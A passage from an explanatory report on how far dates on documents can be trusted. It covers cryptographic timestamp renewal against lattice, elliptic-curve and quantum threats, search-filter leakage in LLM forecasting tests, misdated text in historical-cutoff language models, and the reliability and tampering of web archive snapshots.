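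Anthropic had shown the results to outside cryptographers, who reported in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new algorithm needs vastly more computation against the actual standards than the best earlier attacks. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers. NIST (2026) also assessed the results and said it remained confident in its standards.

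But *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both standards use. This matters more to an archive that needs a signature to last fifty years than to a website that needs one to last a few months. CIRG encourages combining schemes based on different mathematics. An archive could pair ML-DSA with SLH-DSA, another NIST signature standard, which relies only on hash functions.

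The day before the papers appeared, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the main paper's title. He had not added a random string to the title before hashing it, and by the next morning someone had guessed it, as Mowshowitz recounts. Guessing a short text requires no flaw in the hash function. The title was no longer secret, but the hash still showed that Hoskinson had known it on 29 November.

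The third piece of news concerns cryptography already in use. On 2 December three US agencies warned that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of it. They added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Martin (2026) reports, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, that Britain's cyber security agency confirmed the next day that the discovery was unrelated to the lattice papers. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that NIST's post-quantum standards were not affected.

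None of these organisations named the affected algorithms. The US National Security Agency (NSA) listed methods that it wants its users to find and replace. From that list, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are popular because they allow short keys and signatures, are broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Valsorda noted that the agency did not single out RSA. The inference is plausible but unconfirmed, and Matishak and Martin point out that the agency did not call any of the listed methods broken. Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on one such curve, P-256, on 15 March 2027, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026).

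If Valsorda is right, timestamp tokens and transparency-log tree heads signed with these curves are at risk. Bitcoin also uses a 256-bit curve, but only to authorise payments. Someone who forged those signatures could steal coins but could not insert a hash into an old block, because the block headers depend on hashing. The list Valsorda quotes contains no hash functions, but it covers only key exchange, signatures and certificates, so it is little evidence either way about their security.

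Replacing the weak keys will protect new connections and signatures, but it won't repair old ones. A browser needs to check a website's signature only during the visit, but a court may need to rely on a timestamp decades after an authority signed it.

### What quantum computers would change

A large enough quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, to find the secret key behind an RSA or elliptic-curve public key. This would break signatures that are safe from ordinary computers, including those made with 2,048-bit RSA keys, and longer keys would only require a larger machine. The estimated number of physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key fell from a billion in 2012 to 20 million by 2019, according to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically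 relevant quantum computers* reports that the estimate was down to 100,000 by February 2026 and has since reached 10,000.

Shor's algorithm does not work on hashes. Grover's algorithm, the best known general quantum method for finding a second preimage, reduces the work for a 256-bit hash from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸. At a billion steps per second, that would take about 10²² years. So a quantum computer could forge an RSA-signed token from 2025, but it could not find a new text that matches a 256-bit hash anchored that year.

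### Renewing a timestamp

The owner of a weakening timestamp can preserve its date by stamping it again, as Bayer and colleagues described in 1992. The new timestamp must cover both the text and the old token, because stamping the text alone would prove only the new date. It must also use a stronger scheme, and the owner must get it before anyone can forge the old token.

Suppose Ana and Ben each hold a token from 14 October 2025, signed with a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. Ana anchors her text and token in Bitcoin on 10 December 2026. On 1 June 2028, somebody publishes a practical way to forge such signatures, and Ben anchors his text and token only the next day.

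In 2030 both have to prove their dates. Ana's anchor shows that her token existed in December 2026. If nobody could forge such a token then, the authority must have signed it, and her text existed in October 2025. Ben's anchor shows that his token existed on 2 June 2028, when anyone could have forged one. He can prove only that his text existed by June 2028, more than two and a half years after the date he has to prove.

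Ben can't repair this later, even though his token is genuine. After 1 June 2028, a forger could do anything with a fake token that Ben can do with his, so no later test can tell the two apart. He could recover the earlier date only if someone else had put his token in an independent record before the break. For the same reason, a text whose date must stay provable for fifty years needs every renewal in the chain to happen on time.

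The deadline for renewing a signature is the day somebody can first forge it, which may come well before anyone publishes the method. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found were still unpublished when governments began warning about them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA had known of them earlier, which nobody can answer without access to classified information. If Ana's opponent in 2030 were an intelligence agency, her renewal in December 2026 might have been too late.

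Schemes can also weaken with little warning. HAWK, a signature scheme under consideration at NIST, had survived two years of expert review when Claude found a better attack in about 60 hours of work. Anthropic says this cut the expected computation needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its larger versions remain impractical to attack. But an archive that had relied on the smallest version would have learned of the attack too late to renew its tokens.

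RFC 4998, an internet standard that Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch published in 2007, sets out two kinds of renewal for archives. If only the signature is weakening, the archive can hash its old timestamp tokens and get a new timestamp for them, without opening the files they refer to. A single new timestamp can cover millions of tokens if the archive puts them in one Merkle tree.

If the hash function is weakening, the archive must compute a new hash of every file with a stronger function, then timestamp the new hashes together with the old evidence. Timestamping the old hashes alone would not help, because a forger who later finds a second file with the same old hash could attach that file to the renewed proof. An archive that kept the hashes but lost the files can't renew its evidence this way.

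## Can the date attached to a document be trusted?

Most documents never get a timestamp. They have only a date that a person or program attached, and how far that date can be trusted depends on who could set it. On the forum page, "14 October 2025" appears above the post, in hidden metadata that search engines read, and perhaps in the web address. Forum software typically fills in all three from a single database entry, so the matching dates don't independently confirm each other. An administrator can change that entry in seconds.

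### Who sets the date

| Where the date appears | Who can set it | A common honest error |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the page | The author or site owner | Someone updates the text but leaves the old date |
| Metadata in a page or file | The site's software, or anyone who edits the file | Software fills in a default, or resets the date when someone copies the file |
| "Last-Modified" header that a web server sends with a page | Whoever runs the server | Moving a site to a new server gives every page the date of the move |
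| Code commit (a saved change to a program) | The programmer | The clock on the programmer's computer is wrong |
| Search result | The search engine, from clues on the page | It picks up the date of an event or a copyright notice |
| Library catalogue | The cataloguer | The year is that of a series' first volume |

The dates on code commits are less reliable than they look. Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to code, stores two dates with each commit, one for when someone wrote the change and one for when someone added it to the record. Both come from the programmer's computer, and the programmer can set either to any value. Each commit also includes the hash of the one before, like a linked timestamp, but this helps prove the date only if an outsider has kept one of the hashes. Otherwise, someone can fabricate ten years of daily commits in an evening. A hosting service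 such as GitHub keeps its own log of when it received the commits, and the programmer can't edit that log.

Honest errors are common too. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) collected about 102,000 documents through four search services and found a date on only 36.8% of them. Of the dated documents, 6.7% had a date later than the day they were retrieved. These were typically pages about upcoming events, such as previews of sports matches, that carried the date of the event. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research, describes literature searches that filled in 1 January when the month and day were missing. An article from November 2026 would then be dated 1 January 2026 and pass a filter meant to exclude articles published after March.

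Rules for choosing among dates can avoid some of these errors. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) uses a model to date web pages, with instructions to accept visible metadata or a date in a news article's URL and to ignore copyright footers, the dates of events in the text, and the time a search engine visited the page. But the model still gets whatever date the site's owner chose to show.

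### An audit of search engines' date filters

Tests of how well language models forecast events depend on accurate dates. Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often use questions whose answers are already known and restrict the model to pages from before each question opened. Most rely on a search engine's date filter to do this. If the filter lets in later pages, the model can look up the answer, and the test no longer measures forecasting.

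El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries with Google's date filter set to the day the question opened, which gave about 100 pages per question. They repeated the searches on DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 questions.

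gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, graded every page from 0 to 4 for information from after the cutoff. Grade 0 meant that the page had none, or none that mattered to the question. Grade 3 meant a major clue, such as a fact that settled part of the question, and grade 4 meant that the page revealed the answer.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages examined | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
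| Questions with at least a weak clue in some page | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Questions with a major clue or the answer in some page | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with the answer itself in some page | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The percentages for questions are high partly because a question counts even if only one page in a hundred leaks. But a model that reads all hundred pages will still read the one that leaks.

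El Lahib and colleagues compared Brier scores to see how much the leaks help. The Brier score for one forecast is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The final score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

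The same model, gpt-oss-120b, then forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training data ended. It scored 0.244 without any pages and 0.242 with pages free of later information, barely better than answering 50% every time. With pages graded 3 or 4, about five per question, it scored 0.108. A researcher who saw only that score would conclude that the model was a good forecaster. All 93 selected questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the gap shows how much a leak helps when there is one. The average distortion in a forecasting test would be smaller.

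### How later information gets past a date

The most obvious reason a document's date can mislead is that people update pages after publishing them. One forecasting question, which opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's date filter returned a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017. The date was correct, but the database's owners had kept adding launches through 2023. Companies also revise figures they have already published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many data services no longer give the original figures, so a table labelled 1999 may contain numbers that nobody published until 2002.

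Sometimes only the page around the article changes. For the missile question, the filter also returned a 2016 article whose main text had nothing from after the cutoff. But a box of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023, which answered the question.

A page can even reveal an answer by leaving something out. Another question, from 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The filter returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that listed no war, so a reader could infer that there had been none.

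Finally, the date on a page can be wrong. For a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, the search found a page that gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A program that checks search results by the date on each page would have accepted this one.

Leaks of later information become more common as pages age. About 46% of the pages found on Google for questions from 2021 and 2022 had later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. So the date on a page that somebody still maintains becomes less informative every year.

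### How far to trust a model as grader

These figures depend on a language model's judgement of nearly 75,000 pages. El Lahib and colleagues had two people grade 134 of them. The model's grade matched theirs in 76% of cases, counting 0 and 1 as one grade, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. But the researchers had used the same 134 pages to test the model's instructions while improving them, so the model may do worse on new pages.

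Errors are likely in both directions. The grader had the correct answer, which may have helped it find clues that a forecaster would miss. On long pages it was given only selected passages, so it may have missed leaks elsewhere. The same model did the grading and the forecasting, so it could have misread a page the same way both times.

The audit also lacked a comparison group of pages that could not contain later information, which Tao and colleagues created. From 14 September 2026, they searched every two days for news on 150 open prediction-market questions and stored the results from four search services. Once the outcomes were known, they repeated the searches for 60 of the questions on the three services whose date filters could be set to the day of the last stored search.

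Their grader, also a language model, flagged 3% of the stored results and 17% to 27% of the filtered ones. The filtered results practically stated the outcome for 43% of questions with Serper, which returns Google's results, 60% with Tavily and 92% with Exa. The stored results did so for 10%, mostly because the deciding fact was already public or the grader had made a mistake. That rate is too low for false alarms to explain most of the leaks in the filtered results.

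Exa's filter did so badly because it removed every page that Exa dated after the cutoff but let through pages without a date, which were 61% of the results. With the filtered results, Google's model Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 (lower is better), against 0.224 with results stored before the outcome. The leaks took at most a couple of months to appear. Most of the 150 questions were about sports and culture, where sites often replace the preview of a match with its result at the same address.

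### The order of search results

Correct dates on unchanged pages would still not make a search today equivalent to one in the past. A date filter returns

{*d* in S(Q, W_T) : date(*d*) ≤ *t*}

where Q is the query, S is the search engine, W_T is the web as it stands today, and *t* is the cutoff. A person searching at the time would have got S(Q, W_t), from the web as it was then. The filter removes pages with later dates from today's results, but today's search engine has already decided which pages to return and in what order.

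Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. One of the top results explained how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with that date unless the reader knows about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Someone reading about the city in 2018 would have had little reason to start there, because the institute became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

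Paleka and colleagues present such cases as strong suspicions, since nobody outside Google can rerun its 2018 search engine. If they are right, a forecaster can learn something about the future from genuine old documents because someone picked them later, and checking the documents one by one would never reveal this. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with a simple formula based on word counts, or with a ranking model from the period, though either method may find worse pages.

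The same problem affects the dispute over the forum post. If the critic searched old forums after the group had published its answer, the critic knew what to look for. The post may be genuine and correctly dated but still have been one of many conflicting guesses, and nobody in October had reason to prefer it to the others.

### Checking the content instead

Because dates are unreliable, some researchers have a model read every search result and drop those that describe later events. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) first removes the publication date from each result, so the checking model has to rely on the text.

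Combining a date filter with a content check helps a great deal. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used both, and a human-verified audit found information from after the cutoff date in only 1.37% of the results that passed both checks. Its tests allow up to four searches with five results each. If leaks are independent, a model that reads all 20 results has about a one in four chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9863²⁰ ≈ 0.24). Many of these leaks would not reveal the answer, but a long test would still contain some that do.

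Removing a page can also bias the test. Suppose an article predicted in 2023 that a bill would fail, and the newspaper updated it when the bill passed. The filter correctly drops the updated article, but a forecaster in 2023 would have read the original and might have believed it. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model tested without such misleading articles will look better than it is.

### Training a model on old text

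A person can check a few thousand dates by hand, but a training set may have millions of documents. Training a language model on the collection is an indirect way to test all the dates together. If every text predates 1931, for example, the model should not be able to give specific facts about 1936.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text dated before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. They describe such models as free of contamination "by construction", and they also used a program to remove documents with out-of-place phrases. Yet the output of an earlier, smaller version showed clear knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter model's output included some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the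 division of Germany. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Roosevelt and listed the National Recovery Act of 1933. The name could have been a guess, since Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, but the law's title and year could hardly have been.

Even a small share of misdated text can add a lot of later writing to a training set. If 0.1% of the training data for the language model talkie came from after 1930, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 2,000 books.

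Some later text gets into historical collections because catalogues often date every volume of a periodical by the year the series began. That date is correct for the series but doesn't show when a particular volume was written. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913. When the model produced text about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, they traced the fact to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* that was catalogued under 1882, the year the series began. An earlier version of the model produced text about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently drawn from the journal of the House of Representatives, a series that started in 1789.

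Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, audited a collection of 298,102 Polish files dated 1800 to 1918. Before filtering, 331 of them contained the word "hitler". Another 13 were scans from a lending collection of modern books still in copyright, and the catalogue's date field had flagged none of these. Kocur removed 3,733 files, or 2.47% of the text, including 418 duplicates. Where a file's identifier also contained a year, it matched the catalogue in 98.6% of cases. This match doesn't confirm the dates, because a library that has the wrong date for a book may well put it in both places.

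Kocur's audit also shows why it is hard to find later text by searching for modern words and dates. "Stalin" was a surname in the press in 1914, so it could not serve as a sign of later text. A newspaper from 1908 could mention 1968 because a loan would run until then. In an old encyclopedia, "1989" was a scanning error for 1289. Translations cause the opposite problem, because a modern translation can pass as old if a library files it under the original author's period. After the filtering, Kocur still found 79 modern translations under copyright. If every doubtful case in the hand-transcribed part of the collection is counted, up to 0.38% of the whole text could be too late.

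Later text can also enter through documents with the correct date. A modern edition of an old book may have a new introduction or footnotes. Text from before computers also has to be transcribed, and for large collections, text recognition software does most of this from images of the pages. Levine and colleagues found that older software made so many errors that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions. Newer software based on language models is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts that are not on the page. The team is therefore building its own recognition system for historical text.

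### Modern teachers for old models

A model trained only to continue text doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers give it further training on conversations. No chatbot conversations exist from 1930, so Levine and colleagues made the first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. But they then used one modern Claude model to grade talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, the smaller version wrote in lists, like a modern web article. So even if every date in the original collection were right, the finished model would have learned some habits from 2026.

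For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues instead limited each answer in the further training to words from a particular passage written before 1914, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected any answer that broke the rule. A modern Claude model still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and people checked them for later knowledge.

They also removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from the original texts. To measure how much later information remained, they collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and tested the model in two ways. One was to calculate how improbable a description of each event was according to the model. Descriptions of events after 1913 scored about 30% higher on this measure, on average, than those of earlier events. This shows that the cutoff had an effect, but an average can't rule out a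 few leaks.

The other test asked the model directly about 1,744 of the events. A correct answer had to give the year and some true detail that was not in the question. The version with the most further training answered correctly for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of the 1,168 later ones, or about one event. When the year did not have to be right, those figures rose to 20.3% and 0.6%.

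The result for later events is weak evidence that the collection is clean, because the model recalled so few of the earlier events, which its training texts ought to cover. talkie did much better on the events before its own cutoff, with 34.5% right, and got none of the later ones fully right. Yet Levine and colleagues had already shown that talkie knew about the New Deal, and in an earlier run of this test it had dated the New Deal correctly to 1933, so the test missed something talkie knew. Finding a leak proves that later text got in, but failing to find one is little evidence that the collection is clean, particularly if the model is weak.

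### Models with a cutoff for every year

Economists have the same problem with recent text. Suppose they want to know whether a model could have predicted share prices from the news of 2015. If the model was trained on text about 2016, it may seem to predict outcomes that were already in its training data. Economists therefore train point-in-time models, each only on text from before a certain date.

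In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a model on up to a trillion tokens of web text in order of date and saved a copy at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. They say that this eliminates leaks of later information by construction, but that is true only if the dates are right. They took the dates from FineWeb, a public dataset, and describe them as publication timestamps. If the dates came from the publishers, a page published in 2015 and updated in 2019 could end up in the 2015 model with its update. FineWeb consists of snapshots by Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies large parts of the web. If the dates record when those copies were made, they give much better protection, because a copy made in 2015 can't include later updates.

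The further training has a clearer gap. Kelly and colleagues had gpt-5-nano, a small modern model, remove examples containing facts that could go out of date, such as who is president. But they told it to treat "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as timeless, because the statement will never become false. React 18, a tool for building websites, came out in 2022, so that sentence doesn't belong in the training data of a model with a 2013 cutoff. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which describes an earlier family of models called ChronoGPT, uses a better criterion. Its checking model decides whether someone could have written the whole conversation using only knowledge from before 2000.

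That paper also gives a formal argument that its models are free of leaks. For a cutoff τ, the training set contains only texts σ with date(σ) ≤ τ, so no text from after τ can be in it. The logic is sound, but it assumes that date(σ) is correct. The volume of *Mineral Resources* with a catalogue date of 1882 would satisfy the formula for any cutoff from 1882 onward, regardless of when it was actually written.

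Comparing models from a family with different training cutoffs makes dating errors easier to find. Ranke-4B, a family built by a team of economic historians, has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. If a model with a cutoff before an event describes it as accurately as a model with a cutoff after it, the earlier model's training text probably includes something with the wrong date.

A few wrong dates matter more for some uses than for others. In Kelly and colleagues' trading test, portfolios based on the yearly models did about as well as those based on a model trained on text up to 2024, so later text seems to have given little advantage. In the forecasting tests, however, about five pages per question cut the Brier score by more than half.

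### What a date can support

A date is most convincing when it counts against the person who set it. If the developer's own website had a post dated October 2025 that discussed the answer, the developer could hardly argue that the date was too early. If the post is on a forum run by a stranger with no interest in the dispute, the date is probably right too, although an administrator or a hacker could have changed it. If the critic runs the forum, the date is no better evidence than the critic's word.

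Dates can also support conclusions about large collections when an error of a few percent does no harm. A historian can use Kocur's collection to study how Polish spelling changed over the nineteenth century, even if some files are in the wrong decade. But the dates can't guarantee that a model's training data contains nothing about the Second World War, because even one misdated file could discuss it.

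Filtering makes honest errors rarer, and it can disprove a date. If the October post mentions a product that nobody had announced before December, someone wrote at least that part later. Finding no such mention is much weaker evidence that the date is right, especially if someone might have forged the post. Kocur acknowledges that later text gets through the filters if it avoids modern words and dates. A forger can have a language model write that way, run the same filters on the result, and rewrite whatever they catch. The 1.37% that Ma and colleagues measured is a rate for ordinary web pages, whose owners were not trying to deceive anyone, so it doesn't measure how many deliberate forgeries would pass.

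The critic could search the post for references to later events, compare its address with its metadata, and ask the forum's owner for the database entry. If these checks found nothing suspicious, the date would be plausible, but all the evidence would still come from the forum. A copy that somebody else made in October, such as an archive's snapshot, would add independent evidence, because the forum's owner could not have produced it alone.

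## How much does a web archive's snapshot prove?

A web archive copies pages from the live web, stores each copy, called a snapshot, with its time of capture, and lets anyone look up a page as it was on a given day. The largest collection, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, held over 900 billion pages by January 2025 (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, 2025).

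Snapshots have exposed backdating before. Craig Wright, who claimed to have created Bitcoin, produced a cryptographic key that seemed to date from the currency's first days. Digital Journal's *Internet Archive ‘carbon dated’ using Bitcoin technology* reports that a Wayback Machine snapshot from that period showed a different key in use, which helped reveal the fake.

Suppose a Wayback Machine snapshot dated 20 October 2025 shows the forum thread with the answer in it. There is still room for doubt, because the same archive supplies both the page and its date, as WS-DL's *Trusted Timestamping of Mementos* (2017) points out. Most people would accept the snapshot without further checks. DSHR's Blog (2020) observes that, with an archived tweet, they assume the tweet existed and that nobody altered its text or date.

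### From capture to replay

An archive's crawler is a program that works through a list of web addresses. It downloads the page at each address, writes the server's response and the time to a file, and adds any new links to its list. Most archives use the WARC format for these files.

A web page usually consists of many files. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues give the example of a page with 224 files: the main file, 201 images, and 22 scripts and style sheets. The archive captures these files separately, so each has its own capture time.

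When somebody asks for the thread as of 20 October, the archive's software takes the main file from that day and adds a banner with the date. It also rewrites the links so the browser gets the other files from the archive instead of the live web. If the archive has no copy of a file from that moment, it supplies the copy closest in time, which may be seconds or years away. This is harmless for a logo that never changed.

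The snapshot's date may not apply to the replies if the forum keeps them in a separate file. Suppose the archive captured the main file on 20 October but first captured the replies in April 2026. A visitor to the October snapshot would see April's replies under a banner with October's date. The research group published its answer in March, so anyone could have copied it to the forum before the April capture.

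Mixtures of this kind are common. In *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented*, Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2015) found that at most 38.7% of the archived pages they examined were coherent in time, meaning that all their parts existed together at the stated moment, and at most 17.9% were both coherent and complete. These figures count images and style sheets as well as text, so they don't mean that four-fifths of archived articles have the wrong words. The date in the banner reliably applies only to the main file, so anyone who relies on a snapshot should check when the archive captured the file with the relevant text.

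### Changing a snapshot from outside

Lerner, Kohno and Roesner showed in *Rewriting History* (2017) that outsiders could exploit this assembly process. They changed the headlines and pictures that visitors saw in a 2011 snapshot of reuters.com. To do this, they bought an expired domain that the site had used at the time. They did not break into the Internet Archive, and the stored files stayed the same. They switched the attack off after confirming that it worked.

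Researchers found three kinds of flaw in how archived pages were displayed. Some pages still loaded material from the live web. Others combined parts from several sites. A browser normally keeps such parts from interfering with one another, but it dropped this protection because everything now came from the archive's address. And if the archive had never captured some part of a page, whoever now owned that part's address could supply a new version.

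Lerner and colleagues told the Internet Archive about the attacks before publishing. The archive began instructing browsers not to load material from outside it, which blocked many attacks of the first kind. It also began showing when a page's parts were captured, so an expert can notice a part that is much newer than the rest.

These measures did not solve the whole problem. Kirchner and colleagues tested eight archives and found that in seven of them, including the Wayback Machine, publishers could set up their own pages in a way that let them change the snapshots later. Publishers could also recognise an archive's crawler and send it a different page from the one human readers saw. The researchers reported this to the archives in April 2025. Perma.cc, an archive run by a Harvard library group, released a series of fixes, and the Internet Archive acknowledged the findings and discussed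 possible remedies.

This kind of manipulation is therefore unlikely for the forum post if a stranger runs the forum. If the critic runs it, somebody with technical knowledge should examine the stored main file instead of the page as a browser displays it. Many archives provide this file on request, without the archive's banner and rewritten links.

### Altered snapshots at archive.today

Archive.today was the only archive in which publishers could not change the snapshots of their pages. According to the volunteer group Archiveteam, it stores a static copy of each page and a screenshot, so a snapshot has no scripts that could change it later. This does not stop the archive's operator, whose identity is unknown, from altering snapshots.

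In January 2026, archive.today began using its visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with requests. The blog's author, Jani Patokallio, had written in 2023 about who might be behind the archive. On 7 February, English Wikipedia's editors opened a formal discussion about whether to keep linking to the archive. Mitchsavl reports in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* that evidence emerged on 18 February that the operator had also altered snapshots.

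The changes concerned "Nora", an alias of the operator. According to Wikipedia's article on the archive, the operator had replaced "Nora" with "Jani Patokallio" in snapshots of a blog post connected with the alias. The replacement also appeared in a comment form that had read "Comment as: Nora".

An operator who can alter a snapshot can also change it back, and a later visitor would find nothing wrong. But an editor had posted links to archived copies of the altered pages. Megalodon, an unrelated Japanese archive, has one from 19 February. It shows what archive.today was displaying that day, and archive.today's operator can't edit it.

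The discussion closed on 20 February with a decision to stop using the archive and remove every link to it. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports more than 695,000 links on about 400,000 pages. The editors did not want to send readers to a site that used visitors' computers for attacks, and they could no longer rely on its snapshots to verify what a source had said. 3DTested's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to archive today* reports that an estimated 15% of the links, or roughly 104,000, had no replacement.

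In the comments under the article, Mitchsavl asked how anyone could trust such an operator not to alter large parts of the archive with an automated tool. Another editor later objected that this was a single case in unusual circumstances. Mitchsavl replied by citing the operator's earlier misconduct, such as using an unapproved bot to add links to the archive in Wikipedia articles. The objection is fair about the number of false snapshots, since nobody has shown that the operator changed many. But readers can't tell which ones the operator changed. If archive.today had the only copy of the October post, the only evidence for its date would come from an anonymous person who has falsified snapshots before.

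### Pages without a snapshot

The group can't prove that the post didn't exist in October by pointing to the lack of a Wayback Machine snapshot, because the archive is missing even some pages that are easy to find. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) examined a sample of web addresses and found that the Wayback Machine had 72% of them. Another 18% were still live but had no snapshot. Since 74% of the sample was live, about one in four live pages had never been archived.

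A crawler may never find a link to a page, or a login form may block it. It may visit a thread the day before a post appears and return after a moderator has deleted the post. Site owners can also have their sites excluded from the Wayback Machine, which can hide snapshots the archive already has. Archiveteam's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine* tracks these sites, and its editors were still updating it in August 2026.

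News sites are increasingly missing from the Internet Archive too. Early in 2026 the journalism site Nieman Lab reported that publishers including the New York Times, the Guardian and USA Today Co. had begun blocking the Archive because they feared AI companies would collect their articles from it as training data. According to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026), Nieman Lab had counted more than 340 US local news sites that limited the Archive's access by May, many of them owned by five of the country's seven largest local newspaper companies. Sandlin (2026), in *Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition*, cites a separate Forbes count of 23 major news sites that block the Archive's crawler.

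Techdirt accepts that small newsrooms have good reason to worry about AI companies repackaging their work without payment, but argues that many of the large owners mainly want to protect their subscription income. The Internet Archive has responded by restricting bulk downloads and working with the internet company Cloudflare to monitor automated visitors. It is also helping train newsrooms to preserve their own work, and aims to reach 300 by the end of 2027.

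A newsroom's own archive can preserve its articles, but it can't replace an outsider's copy as evidence of their dates. If a newspaper that blocks every archive adds an article to its website in 2027 and dates it 2026, there may be no snapshot to disprove the date. Publishers who block archives to keep their text away from AI companies therefore make it harder to expose backdated synthetic articles on their own sites.

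A 20 October snapshot of the thread *without* the post would help the group much more than no snapshot at all. It would suggest that the post was not on that page when the crawler visited, although the forum might have sent the crawler a different version. It wouldn't rule out a copy of the answer on another site.

### Independent copies and signed captures

A second archive's copy is the simplest way to strengthen a snapshot. If the Wayback Machine and Perma.cc both captured the answer in October, a forger would have had to mislead both archives at the time or corrupt both later. The LOCKSS system applies this principle across many libraries, which hold copies, compare them and repair any that differ. DSHR's Blog (2017) explains that having many copies and no central control makes it hard for even a powerful attacker to change the record.

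The copies should stay separate during the comparison. When Ainsworth and colleagues used several archives to fill in missing parts of pages, the pages became 3.1% to 4.1% more complete on average, but less coherent in time.

Agreement between archives proves less if the archives are not independent. Nelson (2018), in *Blockchain Can Not Be Used To Verify Replayed Archived Web Pages*, warned of a growing incentive to create networks of fake archives. Ten archives that one person set up last month, all with matching snapshots from October, are no better evidence than one. Real archives can also disappear. Of the 17 archives that Nelson's team followed for 11 months, one went offline, making all 979 of its sampled pages unavailable.

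Common Crawl, the source of the web text in the FineWeb dataset, lets anyone download its capture files, whereas the Internet Archive's WARC files are generally not public. Research groups and companies have kept copies of many Common Crawl releases. If the forum post is in a release from October 2025, an insider at Common Crawl could not add or change it now without creating a mismatch with those copies. But each release covers only part of the web, so the post's absence would be weak evidence that it didn't exist then.

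People can also make captures that are harder to dispute later. WACZ, a newer format that packages WARC files with their indexes, allows a capture service to sign the result. According to a help page from PageCrawl, a company that offers such captures, the signed file includes the signing service's name and an RFC 3161 timestamp. PageCrawl also anchors a hash of the file in Bitcoin. These timestamps guard against later tampering, but the service could have signed a false page at the time of capture, so readers still have to trust that it visited the real site.

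Anyone can timestamp a web page saved on their own computer, and *Easy Cryptographic Timestamping of Files* recommends doing so for controversial investigations. However, they could have edited the page before timestamping it.

An ordinary secure connection does not solve this problem. A website proves its identity at the start of the connection, but after that both sides use shared secret keys to protect the page, so the visitor could fabricate a convincing record of what the site sent. Systems such as TLSNotary split the visitor's key with a third party during the visit, so that the visitor alone can't forge the record. The third party then signs a statement that others can check. This would prove what the forum's server sent, provided the visitor and the third party did not collude, but nobody can create such a proof for a visit that has already ended.

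### Why replayed pages defeat ordinary hashes

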